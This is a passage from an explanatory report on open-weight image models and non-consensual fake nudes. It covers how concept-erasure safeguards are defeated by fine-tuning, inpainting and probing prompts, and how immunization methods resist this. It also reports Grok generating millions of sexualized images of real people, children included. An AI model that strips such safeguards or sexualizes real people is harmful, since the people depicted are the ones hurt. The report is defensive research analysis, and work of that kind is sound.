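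One study applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles, then tested for remaining knowledge of the erased concepts without changing the weights. With ordinary prompts, every method seemed to work, since a classifier recognized the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the images. In a more probing test, that figure rose to 71% for UCE and 66% for the version of ESD that changes only cross-attention. It reached 6% for STEREO and stayed below 1% for gradient ascent, which trains the model to be bad at generating the concept.

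The methods that removed a concept more thoroughly also did more damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the classifier recognized unrelated concepts in only 52% or 53% of the pictures meant to show them, compared with 75% after UCE. If the erased concept were nudity, the related concepts most at risk would probably be skin, swimwear and the human figure, which a general image model needs.

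No single test reliably predicted the results of the others. With STEREO, the removed concept reappeared in 21% of the pictures in another test. A method that had looked strong against written requests did no better than weaker ones at inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of a picture. Since nudify apps often use inpainting, a releaser that tests its safeguard only with written requests could miss an important weakness.

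Lu and colleagues' distinction suggests why erasure is often fragile, though they did not study nudity. If a concept is only hidden, someone modifying the model has to restore a connection, which should take less training than teaching the model what the concept looks like.

### Harmless fine-tuning can bring erased content back

Some modifiers undo erasure without meaning to. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the models on harmless pictures. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. In another, they erased self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, which they grouped as unsafe content. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased content in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, for four of the methods:

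| Method | Erased celebrities, before and after fine-tuning | Unsafe content, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 65% → 67% |

UCE's figures barely changed after fine-tuning. This is a success for celebrities, but 65% of its pictures in the other task were unsafe even before fine-tuning, so there was probably little erasure to undo. UCE also did worst of the methods in Lu and colleagues' more thorough test. Apparently, a concept can survive in a form that ordinary fine-tuning does not bring back but a deliberate search can find.

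Pictures of other celebrities are harmless, but they still train the model to draw famous faces. Erased sexual content can also return after harmless fine-tuning, though. In *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several erased models for 200 steps on two harmless collections of characters, art styles and other subjects. In the model erased with AdvUnlearn, the share of test pictures with sexual content rose from 1.8% to 10% on one collection and 30% on the other. The original model, with nothing erased, produced it in 36%. Less of the erased content returned when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures of animals, trees, houses and desks. In a model erased with one version of ESD, nudity rose from 6% to 15% after 300 steps.

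Suriyakumar and colleagues found, in a simplified mathematical model, that an erased concept inevitably returns to some degree whenever fine-tuning changes overlap with the part of the model that held it. They also found that people may get erased content without requesting it. After fine-tuning, one model from which the researchers had erased cars drew a car when asked for an airplane.

These results complicate a proposal that Mai and colleagues mention, which is to hold modifiers liable for harmful capabilities that their fine-tunes introduce. Suppose Alder erases nudity from its model, and a small business fine-tunes the model on photos of customers with their dogs. If the new version can draw nudity, a before-and-after comparison will suggest that the business introduced this ability, even though its photos contained no nudity and the ability came from Alder's training data.

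A fairer test would consider what the modifier trained on and what it knew. The hobbyist who deliberately fine-tunes on explicit images is responsible for restoring the model's ability to produce them, even if Alder's weak safeguard made that easy. The dog-portrait business is at most responsible for failing to test its model before offering it to customers, and that depends partly on whether Alder warned that the erasure might not last. Alder deserves little credit for an erasure that disappears under ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to release weights.

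### Immunization as a problem on two levels

Ordinary erasure concerns the weights on the day of release. Immunization also takes into account where fine-tuning would move them. On the inner level, the developer imitates a modifier who starts from the released weights θ and trains for k steps on harmful pictures, ending at weights θₖ. On the outer level, the developer looks for the θ that minimizes

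L_benign(θ) − λ · L_harm(θₖ)

L is the loss, the model's error in estimating noise. A low benign loss means the model still draws ordinary things well, and a high harmful loss means it still draws harmful things badly after k steps. λ sets how much resistance counts relative to ordinary quality. Since training moves the weights towards a lower loss, the developer wants starting weights from which the path to a low harmful loss is long or almost flat, while harmless subjects remain easy to learn.

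Someone fine-tuning a released model may train it for thousands of steps, but simulating each step takes memory and computing time. Developers therefore simulate only a few steps and hope that the safeguard also withstands longer training.

Pan, Gao and colleagues proposed an early defence in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, drawing on models' tendency to lose old abilities as they learn new ones. When Li, Gu and colleagues tested two versions of it, picture quality fell, and FID rose from the original model's 16.9 to 31.7 and 47.2. Both versions were only slightly more durable than ordinary erasure.

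### Meta-unlearning slows relearning

Gao and colleagues' method, meta-unlearning, adds an immunization term to an existing erasure method. They argue that harmless concepts left in the model, such as skin, help it relearn nudity, and their method turns this connection against the modifier. Let gₕ be the gradient of the harmful loss, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and let g_b be the same for harmless pictures. Fine-tuning on harmful pictures moves the weights in the opposite direction to gₕ. For small steps, the extra term mainly reduces two quantities:

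‖gₕ‖² and gₕ · g_b

If gₕ, the gradient for harmful images, is small, each step of harmful fine-tuning improves those images only slightly. If its product with the gradient for related harmless images, gₕ · g_b, is negative, the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, so a step that improves harmful images makes the harmless ones worse. In one demonstration, the model could not draw a recognizable woman after a single step of harmful fine-tuning. It partly recovered over the next eleven steps.

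The researchers added the meta-unlearning term to six erasure methods and variants on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on sexual images for up to 300 steps. With the version of ESD that changes the whole model, nudity appeared in 32% of test pictures after 50 steps without the term and in 2% with it. After 300 steps, the figures were 56% and 33%. Across all six, the protected models produced nudity in 13% to 49% of the pictures after 300 steps. Meta-unlearning therefore delays relearning but does not prevent it. Simulating five steps instead of one made the protected model less resistant.

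The protected models drew ordinary subjects about as well as models with erasure alone. To show that the protected models can still learn harmless material later, Gao and colleagues mainly offer sample pictures, which look normal after 100 steps. These samples are weaker evidence than a measurement because a reader can't judge how typical they are.

### ResAlign resists mostly accidental damage

Li, Gu and colleagues designed their method, ResAlign, with ordinary fine-tuning in mind. It looks for weights that minimize

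harm(θ) + α · damage(θ) + β · [harm(θ′) − harm(θ)]

where harm is the model's ability to draw sexual content, damage is its loss of ordinary ability, and θ′ is the model after someone has fine-tuned it. The bracket is the harm that fine-tuning brings back. To avoid tracking every step from θ to θ′, the researchers treat θ′ as the point that best fits the new pictures without moving far from θ. They can then estimate from the end point alone how a change to θ would affect it. They also vary the pictures, fine-tuning method and number of simulated steps, from 5 to 30, so that the protection doesn't depend on one imagined modifier.

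They argue that this works because of the shape of the loss. Ordinary erasure may leave the weights at a sharp point, where even a small change restores much of the harmful ability. The added bracket favours flatter regions, where the same change restores less of it.

ResAlign left sexual content in 0.1% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's test pictures. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on the two harmless collections, the rates were 1.9% and 6.9%. Meta-unlearning, which was designed mainly to resist harmful fine-tuning, had rates of 11.3% and 15.2% in the same test. ResAlign's rate stayed low when the researchers continued to 500 steps, and the method also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL.

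The protected model still learned harmless subjects well. When the researchers taught it a particular dog, its pictures scored 0.861 for resemblance, compared with 0.876 for the unprotected model. For faces, the scores were 0.551 and 0.567. Preserving this ability was deliberate, since people have many innocent reasons to teach a model a face, but it means that ResAlign does nothing to stop likeness adapters and could protect Maya only by keeping nudity out of the model.

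Deliberate misuse is a harder test. As Li, Gu and colleagues mixed more sexual images into the fine-tuning data, harm rose for every method. Once a fifth of the images were unsafe, most of the other methods approached the original model's level of harm, while ResAlign stayed well below it. The researchers still think perfect resistance may be impossible, because an adversary can always teach the model the erased ability as if it were new.

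### GIFT and its 2,500 steps

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) also uses two levels, but its inner level preserves the model's ability to generate safe pictures instead of simulating an attack. The outer level makes the model worse at the harmful concept by raising the loss on harmful pictures and pushing the model's internal signals for them towards random noise.

The noise is meant to turn hiding into removal. A model can give a useless final answer while its earlier layers still carry usable information. Abdalla and colleagues put this as an inequality, where x is the harmful input, z an internal signal and y the output:

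information shared by x and z ≥ information shared by x and y

Reducing what reaches the output therefore doesn't guarantee that the information has left the layers inside. Scrambling those layers attacks the larger quantity directly.

For the test on sexual content, the researchers used 20 explicit images to build the defence and another 20 for the attack. They compared GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier immunization method. ESD's protection soon disappeared. IMMA blocked relearning but also made the model worse at learning harmless things. With GIFT, the model produced noisy or failed images for explicit prompts and could still learn a safe subject. Another 1,000 steps of training on a harmless scene improved both results, but the researchers leave the explanation to future work.

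Kamachee and colleagues cite GIFT as resisting up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content. Abdalla and colleagues tested it at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps but no further, so it might fail soon afterwards or last much longer. The protection held less well for art styles. The model produced nothing in Van Gogh's style until about step 600, then began to produce pictures resembling the training examples, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat.

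A run of 2,500 steps is long compared with the other experiments. Li, Gu and colleagues used 200 by default and cite earlier work in which as few as 20 steps largely restored an erased model's unsafe abilities. But at one second per step, a speed that depends on the model and hardware, 2,500 steps take only about 42 minutes. A novice following the kind of 15-minute tutorial that Hawkins and colleagues found might give up, but someone building a fine-tune for thousands of users would hardly be delayed. The attack also used only 20 pictures, so it is weak evidence about a modifier who has many more.

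GIFT also protects against only one concept at a time and requires representative examples of the unwanted content. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee full immunity and that later adaptation methods might get around it.

### Measuring durability

Steps are easy to count, but a step on a large model with many pictures takes more computing than one on a small model with few. A releaser could make its results easier to interpret by also reporting the computing time, money and number of pictures the attack required. It should continue the attack until the safeguard fails, or say that it stopped before then.

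*TamperBench* (2026), a testing framework for language models, tries many kinds of tampering with many settings and judges a safeguard by the worst result. It also checks that the altered model is still useful, because some models looked dangerous by the usual scores even though tampering had ruined the abilities that would have made them dangerous. An equivalent test for image models would check whether the tampered model's pictures are convincing, as well as whether a detector finds nudity in them.

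The benchmark also distinguishes accidental tampering from malicious tampering. The average result matters for accidental damage, because most businesses that fine-tune a model will do so in fairly ordinary ways, but the best attempt matters more for deliberate attacks, because a successful attacker can share the working fine-tune online. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of defeating a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

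### Newer models and commercial releases

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Newer models, including Flux, have a different internal design, and the old methods don't always work on them. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) argues that the original form of ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, because the newer model removes noise on a different kind of schedule.

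Researchers have begun to adapt concept erasure to newer model designs. *EraseAnything++* (2026) reports that hostile prompts succeed less often against its method than against the others it compares. Fine-tuning is a different threat, because someone who retrains the weights doesn't need clever wording. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) still relies mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to save computing time. Its preliminary study of Flux covers Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse, which are poor proxies for nudity.

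The latest results on fine-tuning are mixed. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that some of a model's attention heads, the small units that combine information from different parts of the input, change little when people fine-tune it. When a model with an erased concept was fine-tuned, these heads tended to move back towards their original behaviour, so an erasure stored in them was likely to fade. Their method changes other parts of the model instead, and they report that erased concepts return less readily. But *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a method designed to delay relearning that proved about as vulnerable as existing ones when the researchers attacked Stable Diffusion with a standard training algorithm.

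There is little public evidence that commercial releasers use immunization. Black Forest Labs reports adversarial training against NCII for its editor Kontext, but that doesn't show how well the protection survives fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten open video model families. Only the technical report for Nvidia's Cosmos discusses safeguards added after training, and none of the families' reports describes tests under fine-tuning. Kamachee and colleagues think the methods developed for image models would also work on video models, and that even brittle ones are a useful barrier.

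The computing required is a poor excuse for leaving such protection out of a small model, since ResAlign took about an hour on one graphics processor for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model with 20 or 80 billion parameters would need far more computing, and its developer would have less evidence that the method worked. That developer could reasonably decline to promise lasting protection but could still try the method on its model and publish the result.

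## If unsafe models are already public, does a careful release still matter?

Even a safeguard that no fine-tuning could remove would protect only the model that contained it. People who want fake nudes could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.x, SDXL or any other model they had already downloaded. This is the main objection to the claim that more care by Alder would have reduced the total harm rather than just moved it to another company's model.

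### The argument that care is futile

Nobody can withdraw model weights that are already public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that many prominent image models can run on an iPhone or a MacBook. New models are also fairly cheap to train. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) points out that licensing only the models that take the most computing power to train would miss the ones used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because image models need far less.

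A careful developer can't count on every rival to be careful, and one careless rival can supply everyone with an unsafe model. The careful developer also has to pay for filtering and testing, and it may lose users, as Stability AI apparently did with Stable Diffusion 2. If those users go to a careless rival, people will build their tools and adapters for the rival's model, and the developer's restraint will mainly have helped that rival become the market leader.

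Old models stay in use. Cui and colleagues collected fake sexual images from 4chan in early 2026 and used a commercial detector to identify the most likely source of each fully generated one. Stable Diffusion and SDXL, released in 2022 and 2023, accounted for 42.4% of those images.

The disagreement can be put as a formula. If a careless release would lead to M fake nudes, a careful one prevents

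M × (1 − s − b)

where s is the share that people would make with another model instead, and b is the share they would make by defeating the safeguard. If M is 1,000, s is 0.80 and b is 0.15, care prevents 50 images. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. People who think care is futile believe that s and b add up to nearly 1. The formula also leaves out quality, since an older model may produce a less convincing picture.

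### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for estimating marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what existing tools already make possible. They had found that people arguing about open models were often answering different parts of the question. When they checked seven studies of misuse, covering subjects from phishing to CSAM, six left parts of the analysis incomplete. They applied their own six steps to NCII:

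1. Identify the threat. Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know to make them sexual.
2. Describe the risk without open models. People were already making fake nudes with Photoshop and face-swap tools, and by 2020 a single Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The older software was already widespread and hard to control, but social networks could limit the spread of the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinated their removal across platforms.
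4. Look for evidence of added risk. Modifiers can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts find the result much easier to use than Photoshop. Users can also get around safeguards that a closed service could enforce.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk. Preventing the spread of general image models is mostly not feasible, but acting against fine-tunes made for NCII is feasible and warranted.
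6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will continue to misuse the ones already released.

They concluded that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for NCII and that plausible defences seem hard. Their team included staff from Hugging Face, the open-model group EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, so general hostility to open release probably doesn't explain the finding. The US telecommunications agency NTIA used the same definition and also found that open models increase risk compared with both closed models and older tools. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* adds that open models generate most AI-made CSAM and NCII, though it acknowledges that precise estimates are difficult.

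Kapoor and colleagues compared a world that has open image models with one that doesn't. Alder is deciding whether to add one more model to a world that already has Stable Diffusion, Flux and Wan, so neither conclusion settles what it should do. Open image models may have added a great deal of harm as a group even if the next ordinary one adds very little. The harm a single release adds depends on how far the model exceeds what is already public. A model that draws slightly better portraits probably adds little risk, but the first open model to make convincing video from one photo could add a lot.

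Kapoor and colleagues also caution that their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risk with the benefits of releasing the model or the downsides of withholding it.

### Friction, habits and newer models

Kamachee and colleagues argue that a careful release still matters when unsafe models are already public, rejecting what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They point out that many perpetrators are teenagers, and that a safeguard an expert can defeat may still stop someone acting on impulse. Safeguards can also prevent people from generating explicit images by accident, and they make people who deliberately remove them a clear target for lawmakers.

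This reply is weaker for base models than it first appears, because teenagers who use nudify apps never handle the weights, and neither do the people on 4chan who post a photo and ask someone else to make the fake nude. The most prolific producer that Cui and colleagues identified made 780 images and videos. A safeguard in the weights affects most teenagers only if it deters or delays app operators and producers like this one, or leaves them with a worse product.

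Kamachee and colleagues also argue that the first widely available releases shape what people build and expect later. SDXL's continuing popularity fits this argument. It accounted for 36.4% of the generated images of celebrities on 4chan and 18.2% of those of other people, a difference that Cui and colleagues attribute to the many celebrity adapters available for it. But this is a reason for care mainly when a technology is new, because a developer releasing an ordinary image model today is too late to shape the habits that formed around Stable Diffusion in 2022.

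The best evidence that a careful release still matters is that many people move to newer models. Of the 4,216 fine-tunes that Cui and colleagues found through links on 4chan, 29.5% were made for Flux, which came out in 2024. Flux also produced 15.3% of the generated images on the site. The shift is much clearer for video. Wan, whose technical report dates from 2025, produced 66.5% of the generated videos. HunyuanVideo came second with 7.3%, so Stable Video Diffusion, from 2023, produced at most that share, even though it was also free to download. These figures depend on the detector's best guess about each item, but Wan would still lead if many of those guesses were wrong.

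If Alibaba had made Wan much harder to adapt, many of its users would probably have turned to the next-best open model and made less convincing videos until a careless rival released a model as good as Wan. If that took a year, Alibaba's care would have delayed the more convincing videos by a year. That benefit is limited, but it would have mattered to the people depicted in that year's videos.

### Does the piracy analogy carry over?

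Kamachee and colleagues support their case for friction with research on digital piracy. They cite a 2023 piece by Michael Smith for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, which concluded that removing links to pirated content from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%. Determined people could still find a free copy, but some others bought a legal one instead.

The finding shows that an incomplete barrier can change behaviour, but the percentage can't be applied to fake nudes. It measures a rise in legal sales, not a fall in piracy. Suppose a film has 100 legal sales and 200 pirated copies, and removing the links leads to 12 more sales. Even if every new buyer would otherwise have pirated the film, piracy falls by only 6%. With 50 pirated copies, the same 12 sales would mean a fall of 24%.

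Unlike a film pirate, Daniel also has no lawful way to get what he wants, a fake nude of Maya. That might make him give up more readily than a film pirate, or it might make him search harder. Removing search links is more like hiding nudify sites from search results than like filtering a model's training data. The analogy therefore supports action by search engines and model hubs more strongly than it supports action by releasers.

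A study of fake sexual images themselves points the other way. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and a week later one of the largest deepfake forums closed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined activity on three other websites. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of activity in sections for other kinds of pornography that had closely matched activity in the fake-image section before the two events. They used it to estimate how the fake-image section would have developed without those events.

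Activity rose above the estimate on all three sites. On average, 4chan's adult request board had about 3,294 more posts a week than expected. The fake-image section of a second site had 737 more, and the AI section of a third had 103 more. Two other sections of the third site showed no significant change.

The law and the closure may not have caused the increase. The second site's activity began to climb in March, before either event. AI video generators also improved during 2025, which would draw people to sections for AI fakes without affecting ordinary pornography. Still, the results make it unlikely that the two events caused a large drop on these sites.

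Danaher and Smith, two of the researchers behind the piracy findings, have documented a similar failure. With Zeng, they studied what happened after two large sex-advertising sites closed in 2018, when Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, advertisements and visits to offshore sites increased within months. Friction evidently works only in some markets.

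However, models may be harder to replace than websites. A forum's members can move to another site within days, but they can't train a new Wan and can only fine-tune base models that companies have released. Displacement should therefore be weakest when a carefully released model has no close rival.

### Grok and the safety of closed models

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer, and Grok's image editing in the winter of 2025 to 2026 supports their warning. Before then, someone who wanted to publish a fake nude usually had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) that X combined these steps in a single public reply.

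The New York Times made one count of the results, which Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) describe in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made another, which The Decoder details in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, after X had restricted the feature.

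| Who counted | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million images (41%) sexualized women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted analysis of 20,000 images chosen at random from 4.6 million | About 3 million images (65%) sexualized adults or children |
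| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | An AI model flagged conversations, and one person checked each flagged case | 1,526 of 50,041 image conversations (3.05%) sexualized a real person at a user's request |

The first two counts differ partly because the New York Times counted only images of women, while CCDH included men and children. CCDH also used a broad definition that covered anyone in underwear or swimwear. Both counts include sexualized images whether or not the person depicted had consented. CCDH extrapolated its estimate of more than 23,000 images of children from the 101 it found in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

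Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted a peak of 7,751 sexualized images an hour. The New York Times total averages about 8,300 an hour over nine days, which is higher than Oh's peak, probably because the two used different definitions or saw different portions of the images. The scale is clear despite this discrepancy. By comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its height in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

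Limiting the feature to paying users greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January 2026, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. A day later, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still online. Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private.

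The fall from 65% to about 3% exaggerates the improvement, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition and counted conversations instead of images. They found that the abuse continued throughout the five weeks they studied. Nine accounts were responsible for 20.3% of the cases, so X could perhaps have prevented a fifth of the abuse in the sample by suspending them.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The following month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

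The episode disproves the claim that private weights make a model safe, but not the narrower claim that a company with private weights can stop misuse if it chooses to or a court orders it to. A permissive closed service also gives abusers another alternative to a carefully released open model, which strengthens the argument that careful release is futile for as long as the service stays permissive. But the company can quickly remove that alternative by restricting the service, whereas nobody can recall weights that are already public.

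Researchers disagree about how much abusers rely on closed models. Cui and colleagues found that all the leading models on 4chan were open. But they could not reliably trace altered photographs to a model, and people used Grok on X to alter photographs. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), another study of 4chan, counted mentions of models instead, and found that Grok accounted for 12.9% and Stable Diffusion for 11.7%. People may mention a model without using it, so neither study gives a reliable estimate of Grok's share of use.

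### What open release is good for

Defenders of open weights argue that openness has benefits as well as enabling abuse. Summarizing earlier work, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, lists competition, faster innovation and a wider distribution of power among them. On power, Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer of a closed model decides alone what it may produce, whereas anyone with the weights of an open model can make a different choice. An artist or a small company does not have to accept one firm's view of what is tasteful, political or too violent.

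Local use also protects privacy. A hospital could adapt a model to its own scans without sending them to another company, and a photographer could edit a client's unpublished pictures at home. But people can also use this privacy to hide abuse, and a releaser can't offer it to the hospital without also offering it to Daniel.

Research is a particularly strong reason to release model weights. Most experiments on concept erasure and immunization required researchers to change a model's weights, which they could do because Stable Diffusion was open. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later, while companies regularly retire closed models. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias or dangerous abilities without the developer's permission. NTIA compares this scrutiny to a long tradition of collaborative testing by civil rights groups.

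Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to these benefits. Weights don't reveal what a model was trained on, so outsiders can't use them alone to check a claim about data filtering. Open models are also unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing hardware. And access doesn't guarantee that researchers will study the most pressing harms, as Qiwei and colleagues found when they looked for defences against NCII in highly cited deepfake research.

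The good reasons to publish weights mostly don't justify publishing them carelessly. A hospital can still adapt a model trained without pornography, and researchers can still inspect it. Kamachee and colleagues value open models for research and for spreading power, so they recommend safeguards instead of a ban. The main conflict is over lawful sexual images, because a developer that filters out nudity also makes that choice for adults who want such images.

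### How to measure the effect of one careful release

The most useful evidence would be a record of what individual modifiers do over time, because a count of the sexual fine-tunes of a carefully released model misses everyone who avoids that model. A hub such as Civitai could take the accounts that published sexual adapters before a careful release and check, without revealing their names, how many adapted the new model, stayed with an old one, moved to a carelessly released rival or stopped. Those proportions would give a first estimate of s and b, at least for people who publish their work.

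Researchers could also adapt the synthetic-control method, which works only if the event being studied doesn't affect the comparison group. If people who reject a careful model move to its rivals, comparing it with those rivals will make the precautions look more effective than they were. Researchers should therefore track the total number of fake sexual images across all models and compare it with something the release is unlikely to affect, such as activity in other kinds of pornography.

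Researchers would also need to study several careful releases. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested their results by pretending that the events had happened to each comparison section in turn, then checking whether the real change stood out from the pretend ones. With ten sections in total, the smallest possible p-value is one in ten, which is too high to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A study of one careful release among the ten video model families that Kamachee and colleagues compared would have the same problem.

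Better tracing of altered photographs would also help, as would records from nudify apps showing when and why they changed models. Researchers can't tell which releases were careful unless developers publish what they filtered, which safeguards they added and how the model performed under fine-tuning.

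## What do releasers do before they publish weights, and what are they asked to do?

A developer's technical report is the obvious place to look for the precautions it took. Kamachee and colleagues read the reports and licences for the ten open video model families they had compared, looking for five kinds of precaution against sexual misuse:

| Precaution | Developers who mention it | Which ones |
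|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual images from training data | 2 | Wan, CogVideoX (by email) |
| Safeguards added after training | 0 | None |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 | Cosmos, CogVideoX (by email) |
| Staged release | 0 | None |
| Licence terms on NCII | 5 | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos |

Most developers who mention a precaution give little detail about it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one short reply, from CogVideoX's. Nvidia's report on Cosmos includes a paragraph about testing for sexual content and CSAM, but the revised version of the review lists no safeguard added after training for any of the ten, Cosmos included. No developer reported testing its model after fine-tuning it for misuse.

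Developers may have taken precautions that the review didn't find. It covered only documents in English, and several of the developers are based outside English-speaking countries. Casper and colleagues, who made a similar table for language, image and video models, warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer left a safeguard out. For Stable Diffusion 1.x, they found no mention of staged release in the 2021 research paper, but Stability AI ran a beta test before publishing the weights in 2022. According to Kamachee and colleagues, that test was not reported to include attempts to make NCII.

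Developers also have a reason not to describe their precautions, because critics can find fault with whatever they describe. Readers can therefore infer little from the table about what the ten developers did, but it is good evidence that outsiders can't check.

### Black Forest Labs, Stability AI and Alibaba

The main releasers of open image models disclose very different amounts. Black Forest Labs gives the fullest account in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), which covers the five open-weight models in its FLUX.2 family. Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* covers April 2024 to April 2025. Alibaba's account of Wan is the single sentence that Kamachee and colleagues found.

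| Releaser | Stated safeguards that shape the weights | Stated safeguards outside the weights | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Filtering of nudity, pornography and known CSAM; several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress NCII and CSAM | Output filters, licence terms, takedown requests | An outside company's tests, with relative results |
| Stability AI | Filtering of sexual images; fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" | Usage policy; filters on its own service | Summary percentages; one test by a police unit |
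| Alibaba (Wan) | Filtering of sexual images | None mentioned | None |

A company called Cinder tested FLUX.2 with about 3,800 prompts. Some requested a forbidden picture outright, some disguised the request, and others asked the model to undress a person in an uploaded photo. People then judged the pictures. Black Forest Labs reports that its fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. It also reports that the finished models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba and Tencent.

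The company published these results only relative to the worst model tested, HunyuanImage 3.0, so a tenfold difference could mean 4 failures per 100 prompts instead of 40, or 1 per 1,000 instead of 10. Outsiders can't check the filtering either, since the European Open Source AI Index, in its *FLUX* entry, found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev], the largest of the five models.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the tests could not measure how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning or adapters. It expects the safeguards to make misuse harder, which is plausible but untested. The company also ran the same tests on its rivals' models to estimate the marginal risk of its own release. But people who want fake nudes can already download thousands of sexual fine-tunes, so unmodified rival models are the wrong baseline. It would be better to compare the best of those fine-tunes with a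 version of FLUX.2 fine-tuned for the same purpose.

Stability AI says it tested all its models for the ability to produce CSAM, using prompts for adult nudity as an indicator, and found problems in 0%. It does not say how many prompts it used or what counted as a problem, and it is unclear whether the 0% describes the models before or after any corrections. The company also reports finding no CSAM in its training data, but it compared only a subset of the data with lists of known images. Its best evidence is that a British police unit tried and failed to generate CSAM with Stable Diffusion 3 before its release.

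A "safety LoRA" is an adapter that suppresses unwanted content. The report doesn't specify whether Stability AI merged these adapters into the weights or supplied them as separate files. A downloader can't simply leave out a merged adapter, but could skip a separate file as easily as a safety checker. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from an industry group on child safety, aims to make test results easier to interpret.

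### Testing a model after fine-tuning it

Because so much misuse involves modified models, Casper et al. and Kamachee et al. want developers to attack their own models before release by fine-tuning a copy on harmful material, then repeating their ordinary safety tests on it. OpenAI did this for its language model gpt-oss. Casper et al. know of no other leading open-weight model that was tested this way before release. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (2026), evaluators typically test open-weight models with tools similar to those they use on closed ones.

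For CSAM, a developer can't lawfully collect the training pictures or generate the results. *Safety by Design* (2025), from the American child-protection nonprofit Thorn, calls for partnerships between companies and public bodies so that this testing can be done legally. *Evaluation without Generation* explores looking for signs of harmful training in the weights, without generating any pictures. This would help a hub examine a suspicious adapter, but it would not show Alder how easily someone could make a harmful one for its model.

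A developer also has to decide what result would stop the release. With enough fine-tuning, almost any capable image model will produce nudity, so a rule against releasing any model that can be fine-tuned to do so would nearly ban open weights. Alder could instead commit in advance to withhold its model if, after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, it made more convincing fake nudes than the best open model already available. Without such a commitment, a company that has paid for an expensive training run will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

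A model that passes the test could still be fine-tuned for harmful uses, because modifiers will try methods the developer did not. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, says that checks on base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse on their own.

### Releasing in stages

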